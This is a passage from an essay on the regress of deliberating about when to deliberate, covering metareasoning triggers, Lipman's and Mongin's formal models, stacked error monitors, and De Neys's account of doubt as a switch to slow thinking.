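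The slow mode needs its own limit, because a planner that searched until it was certain might never stop, and a trigger could restart it as soon as it stopped. Designers cap the number of simulated states or the length of the reasoning. Tabuada proved that his trigger leaves a minimum time between computations, at least for machines that meet his assumptions. With a cap on planning and a signal that takes little computation, all four premises hold and the regress of computation ends.

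### Endless checks at a finite cost

Even if every check needs another check, the total amount of computation can be finite. If each level takes a tenth of the computation of the one below, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 and so on, or about 1.11 times the first level. If each level takes a fraction *q* of the one below, the total is 1 / (1 − *q*) times the first. That is twice the first level when *q* is a half and ten times when *q* is 0.9. When *q* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Mongin uses the same idea to answer the objection that nobody can get through infinitely many stages of reasoning, arguing that each stage might take very little time.

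Thorstad, like Ortega and colleagues, argues that the effort required rises rapidly from level to level. In his example, a person is deciding how much to save for retirement. The next problem up also includes all the methods of working out the amount, and the one after that includes the ways of choosing a method. Each problem contains the one below it, so it can hardly be easier to solve.

Each level takes less computation than the one below it only if it does less. A level that checks one number from the level below can use much less computation, but it can't reconsider everything the lower level considered.

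A physical agent could run only a few levels of checks anyway. Suppose a detector takes 0.17 milliseconds and each check above it takes a tenth as long as the one below it. The seventh level would have to finish in 0.17 nanoseconds, about half a cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second. The agent therefore still has to stop at a check that nothing else checks.

### What the formal models prove

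Economists ran into the regress when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes effort. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an apparent inconsistency. If an agent chooses imperfect actions because finding better ones takes too much effort, it is odd to assume that the same agent chooses a perfect method of deciding.

Mongin shows how the regress can fail to settle, using a simple firm adapted from a more abstract model he published with Walliser in 1988. The firm observes the wage and sets its output by a rule. Programmers write the rule and earn the same wage as the other workers. A rule with more distinct outputs takes more programming. Suppose the wage is either low or high, and the firm would ideally produce 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high one.

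1. If the firm ignores programming, its best rule is "100 at the low wage, 60 at the high wage".
2. If it includes programming, a shorter rule is better. At the low wage it should use "always 100", and at the high wage "always 60".
3. But picking one of these short rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two entries, and someone has to program it. When the firm includes that work too, a shorter rule replaces it, and so on.

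Mongin proves that this series never settles unless the original best rule gives the same output at every wage. Thorstad comments that such a constant rule is usually irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

The result depends on the set-up. Mongin points out that the regress would be quite different if the wage did not affect the cost at every level. In the example, if all rules with a single output take the same amount of programming, the firm also produces 100 or 60 units at every level. Only the rule behind the output changes from level to level, which matters less to an agent that has to act.

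Generalizing from the firm, Mongin calls a way of deciding reflectively coherent if it gives the same answer when the agent applies it to its own deciding as well as to the original problem. Always choosing the best option can fail this test. A routine that chooses the best option up to some level and then keeps the same rule at all higher levels passes easily, though he warns that such routines may be "grossly inefficient". A trigger is a routine of this kind, since it makes one comparison and never reconsiders how it compares.

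Lipman reaches a more hopeful result. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a second prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. These rules determine which prize is better, but the agent has to compute to find out, so its options include trying a calculator before choosing. It may not know whether the calculator can do the job, so its options also include looking for a book of algorithms, and so on. Lipman asks whether this list can ever be complete, meaning that it contains every way of finding out more about the options on it.

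Adding up all the finite levels isn't always enough, because a procedure that runs one computation from every finite level in turn belongs to no single level. Lipman therefore continues the series with transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that the extended series always reaches a complete list if there is a limit on how many levels' uncertainty a single computation can address. Finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and if a deadline limits the number of steps. A physical agent presumably meets these conditions.

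The proof is about models of agents, so it is weaker support for triggers than it might seem. The economist builds the series of levels, and the agent doesn't have to think through it. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete list. Most importantly, Lipman takes the agent's first impression of its options as given and assumes that the agent chooses whichever option looks best, even if that impression is mistaken. He calls explaining where these impressions come from an important and difficult problem. A trigger has to solve a version of that problem, because it turns a first impression of the situation into a decision about whether to think.

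### The threshold as a stored estimate

A trigger arguably only moves the regress, because someone or something has to set it up before the agent meets its first situation. That setup fixes the threshold, the features that describe the situation, and the model or collection of examples that defines what counts as unusual. Together these amount to a stored estimate of the value of computation.

A threshold implies a specific value for how much a needed plan would gain. In the earlier example, where a fast policy is wrong in 1 per cent of states and planning uses up 1 unit of reward, the right threshold depends on that gain, and each threshold is best for only one size of gain.

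| Threshold | Gain from a needed plan that makes this threshold the best |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 |
| −0.16 | 1,000 |

A designer who picks a threshold of 2.2 because it looked reasonable in testing has in effect assumed that planning gains 10 units when it is needed. If that gain rises to 1,000, the agent will still use 2.2. Over 1,000 states, ten of which need planning, it will gain about 4,200 units after the deduction for planning, compared with about 9,300 with the right threshold.

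The rat's cached value for pressing the lever went out of date in the same way when the food became repellent. A trigger is a habit about when to think, so like other habits it is fast but insensitive to change. It saves the agent from working out the value of thinking at each step, just as a cached value saves it from working out the value of an action.

People may store such estimates too. Callaway and colleagues cite research suggesting that people learn from experience to predict how useful a mental operation will be, using features of the task, their current beliefs and the operation itself. Evolution has also set part of the trigger in animals, while training and designers' choices set it in artificial agents. For example, EMPA's designers chose to have it treat a dangerous object within three squares as too close.

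The features a trigger uses matter as much as its threshold. Lipman gives the example of a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is always worse than the second. The player will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the second strategy is moved to row 20,000, the player is more likely to use the first, although the game is the same. A trigger that checks only part of a situation, or checks it in an unhelpful order, can likewise miss a reason to think.

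Moving the computation to an earlier time still reduces the total when the result is reused many times. Callaway and colleagues trained a program on 1.25 million practice episodes to answer questions with two possible answers. That is far too much practice for one question, but over a billion questions it comes to one episode for every 800. The earlier work also doesn't restart the regress of computation, because natural selection involves no deliberation about how to select, and engineers stop tuning when the time or money runs out.

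A trigger moves the regress of justification to the process that set the trigger. The reason to trust that process is usually its good record in past conditions. That record is little evidence of how well the trigger will work in an unfamiliar situation, where the agent needs it most.

### Stopping somewhere and stopping well

Every finite agent has to stop somewhere, so it is no objection to triggers that they do. But this doesn't distinguish a good trigger from the driver's coin. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* starts from the fact that people do stop, and defines the regress problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

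Jon Elster proposed that at some level an agent should simply stop deliberating and settle for an action that is good enough. Thorstad objects that an agent who acts without deliberating has no guarantee of a good enough result. Settling for good enough as a method also requires a standard (for a trigger, its threshold), an order in which to consider the options, and a way to adjust the standard. The agent could deliberate about each of these.

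Herbert Simon, who began the study of rationality under limited resources, held that behaviour is rational in one important sense when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, a good trigger would make the resulting actions rational. Thorstad thinks we should judge the deliberation and the actions separately. A busy parent who gives most of her attention to urgent bills may be using it as well as she can, and may still borrow far more than she can repay. Thorstad would say that she allocated her attention rationally but borrowed irrationally.

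Thorstad therefore proposes judging each level separately, by its own results. An action is rational if no available action is better, and a way of deciding is rational if no available way is better after counting the time and effort it takes. He adds that agents probably face only the first few levels, because they can't act on reasons at higher ones, and that it may well be rational to do no twelfth-order deliberation. A delivery robot that drives on after the customer cancels makes a wasted trip, even if its trigger was the best available for a business in which customers almost never cancel.

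The most promising answer to the regress of justification is to require only that a trigger do at least as well as the alternatives, because its justification then doesn't have to come from a level above. This standard defines what would justify a trigger, but it doesn't show whether a particular trigger meets it. In conditions that nobody has tested, neither the agent nor the designer can make the comparison.

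### Few modes and long practice

Another reply is that choosing how to think is easy if there are few ways to think. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths argued in 2021 that this may explain why people seem to have a fast and a slow system instead of dozens. More systems would fit more situations, but choosing between them would take more time and effort. They found the best number of systems depends on how much situations vary and how hard it is to choose a system, and that under a plausible range of conditions the best set includes one system that doesn't deliberate and one that does.

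The argument explains why a trigger needs only a threshold and not a long menu, but it doesn't show that the agent will choose well from a short one. Lipman's agent chooses between just two prizes, and the right choice depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. The choice of mode also stays simple only if the agent treats each step separately. Over ten steps, two modes allow 1,024 schedules of thinking and four modes allow more than a million, and whether it is best to plan at one step can depend on whether the agent will plan at the next.

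An agent can also learn in advance when to think. Callaway and colleagues tested their method on questions with two answers and on an agent that could simulate any of two to five uncertain actions before choosing one. In the second test, the learned rule earned an average of 0.6535, which is 99.1 per cent of the 0.6596 earned by the best possible rule. The one-step formula earned 0.60, and simulating as often as possible earned only 0.20 because of the penalty for each simulation. They report that, in a more realistic version of the tornado problem, learning when to think was worthwhile even after counting the computation spent deciding what to compute.

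This is good evidence that long practice can replace deliberation about when to deliberate, provided that the agent later meets the same kind of problem. The method of Callaway and colleagues still requires the designer to specify which facts each computation bears on, and they describe this as a design choice that can add knowledge of the task. Labiosa and Hanna made such a choice when they withheld the raw state from their meta-policy to help it handle unfamiliar layouts.

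### A monitor that watches the monitor

Lipman notes that in his model no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. This seems to call for a second monitor, which would be computationally feasible but would catch the first one's mistakes only if it didn't make the same ones.

Suppose all the monitors use the same features, so a tenth of the situations that need planning look ordinary to every one of them. Each monitor independently misses a fifth of the other situations that need planning, and each raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of situations that don't. An alarm from any monitor switches on the slow mode.

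| Number of monitors | Needed plans missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

A second monitor halves the misses, and a third adds little. Adding more monitors never reduces the misses below 10 per cent, but it keeps increasing the false alarms. The remaining misses are silent failures, in which a strange situation produces no signal, so another monitor of the same kind cannot catch them. A monitor with different inputs could help. For example, a probe on a second language model can detect errors that the first model repeats consistently. But the designer would still need a reason to think the second model makes different mistakes.

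### Doubt in human reasoning

Psychologists face the same problem when they explain what makes people stop and think. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Thorstad, researchers at first thought people made this error because they weren't monitoring for mistakes. Later experiments, some by Wim De Neys and his colleagues, compared such puzzles with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. People took longer over the tempting versions and felt less sure of their answers, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

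In 2023, De Neys used this kind of doubt to explain the switch from fast thinking to deliberation. Fast thinking produces several intuitions at once. When one is much stronger than the rest, the person answers with it. When two are about equally strong, the person is uncertain, and deliberation starts if the uncertainty passes a threshold. It continues until the uncertainty has fallen again. Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty is 1 minus the difference in strength and that the threshold is 0.5. Intuitions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.3, so the person answers at once. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.9, so the person stops to think.

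The account avoids the regress of computation, because the doubt is a by-product of fast thinking. It is open to several objections:

- Many people feel the doubt and still answer 10 cents, so the threshold has to carry much of the explanation, and the account doesn't say what sets it. Thorstad points out that some missed errors are the price of not double-checking everything. He cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who traced differences between people partly to how strong an error signal each needs before overriding an intuition.
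- A person who has only one intuition feels no conflict. If past experience has supplied no competing answer, an unfamiliar problem can cause as little doubt as an easy one.
- Two intuitions can be equally strong when nothing much depends on the choice. Thorstad describes a shopper in front of a shelf of artisanal vinegars, almost any of which would do. Her doubt could keep her there for half an hour with nothing to gain.
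- Thinking doesn't always reduce doubt, so a person who can't solve a problem needs some other reason to give up.

The timing of fast and slow reasoning in these puzzles is also controversial, as Thorstad notes, and De Neys's account relies on the right answer sometimes coming quickly enough to compete.

### Evidence from outside the agent

The strengths of a person's intuitions are the person's own estimates, just as a language model's probabilities are the model's own, so a confidence signal computed from such estimates has their faults. A prediction error also depends on what happened, which the agent didn't supply.

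Suppose an agent's model gives outcome A a probability of 0.99, but A happens only half the time. The entropy of the model's prediction is 0.08 bits, however often the agent consults it. The average surprise per outcome is 3.3 bits. After ten outcomes, the agent has accumulated about 33 bits of surprise, when it expected 0.8 based on its model. This gap gives the agent a reason to distrust the model, which it could not have found by consulting the model alone.

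Prediction errors are a better answer than confidence to the regress of justification, because an agent that checks its rule against outcomes isn't relying only on another rule. But outcomes help only under certain conditions.

Surprise can trigger replanning only if the agent observes an outcome. A language model that answers a factual question usually never learns whether it was right, so confidence may be its only signal, whereas one that writes a program can run it and see whether it works. The agent also has to represent the outcome in terms that distinguish success from failure, which the CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward did not do. To tell bad luck from a failed plan, the agent also needs a stored estimate of how noisy the world is and how often it changes. Outside evidence therefore reaches the agent through features and expectations that were fixed earlier and can also be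 wrong.

A confidence trigger can use some of this evidence indirectly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for a language model using questions with known answers, so the threshold reflected how often the model had been right. This evidence applies only as far as new questions resemble the old ones. A detector of unfamiliar input also relies partly on evidence from the world, which it receives before the agent acts. But the designer has to assume that planning helps in unfamiliar states, and that assumption mostly failed in the disturbed Meta-World tasks.

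A robot at the top of a staircase can't wait for an outcome before deciding whether to replan, so it has to act on its uncertainty signal and trust whoever decided what that signal means.
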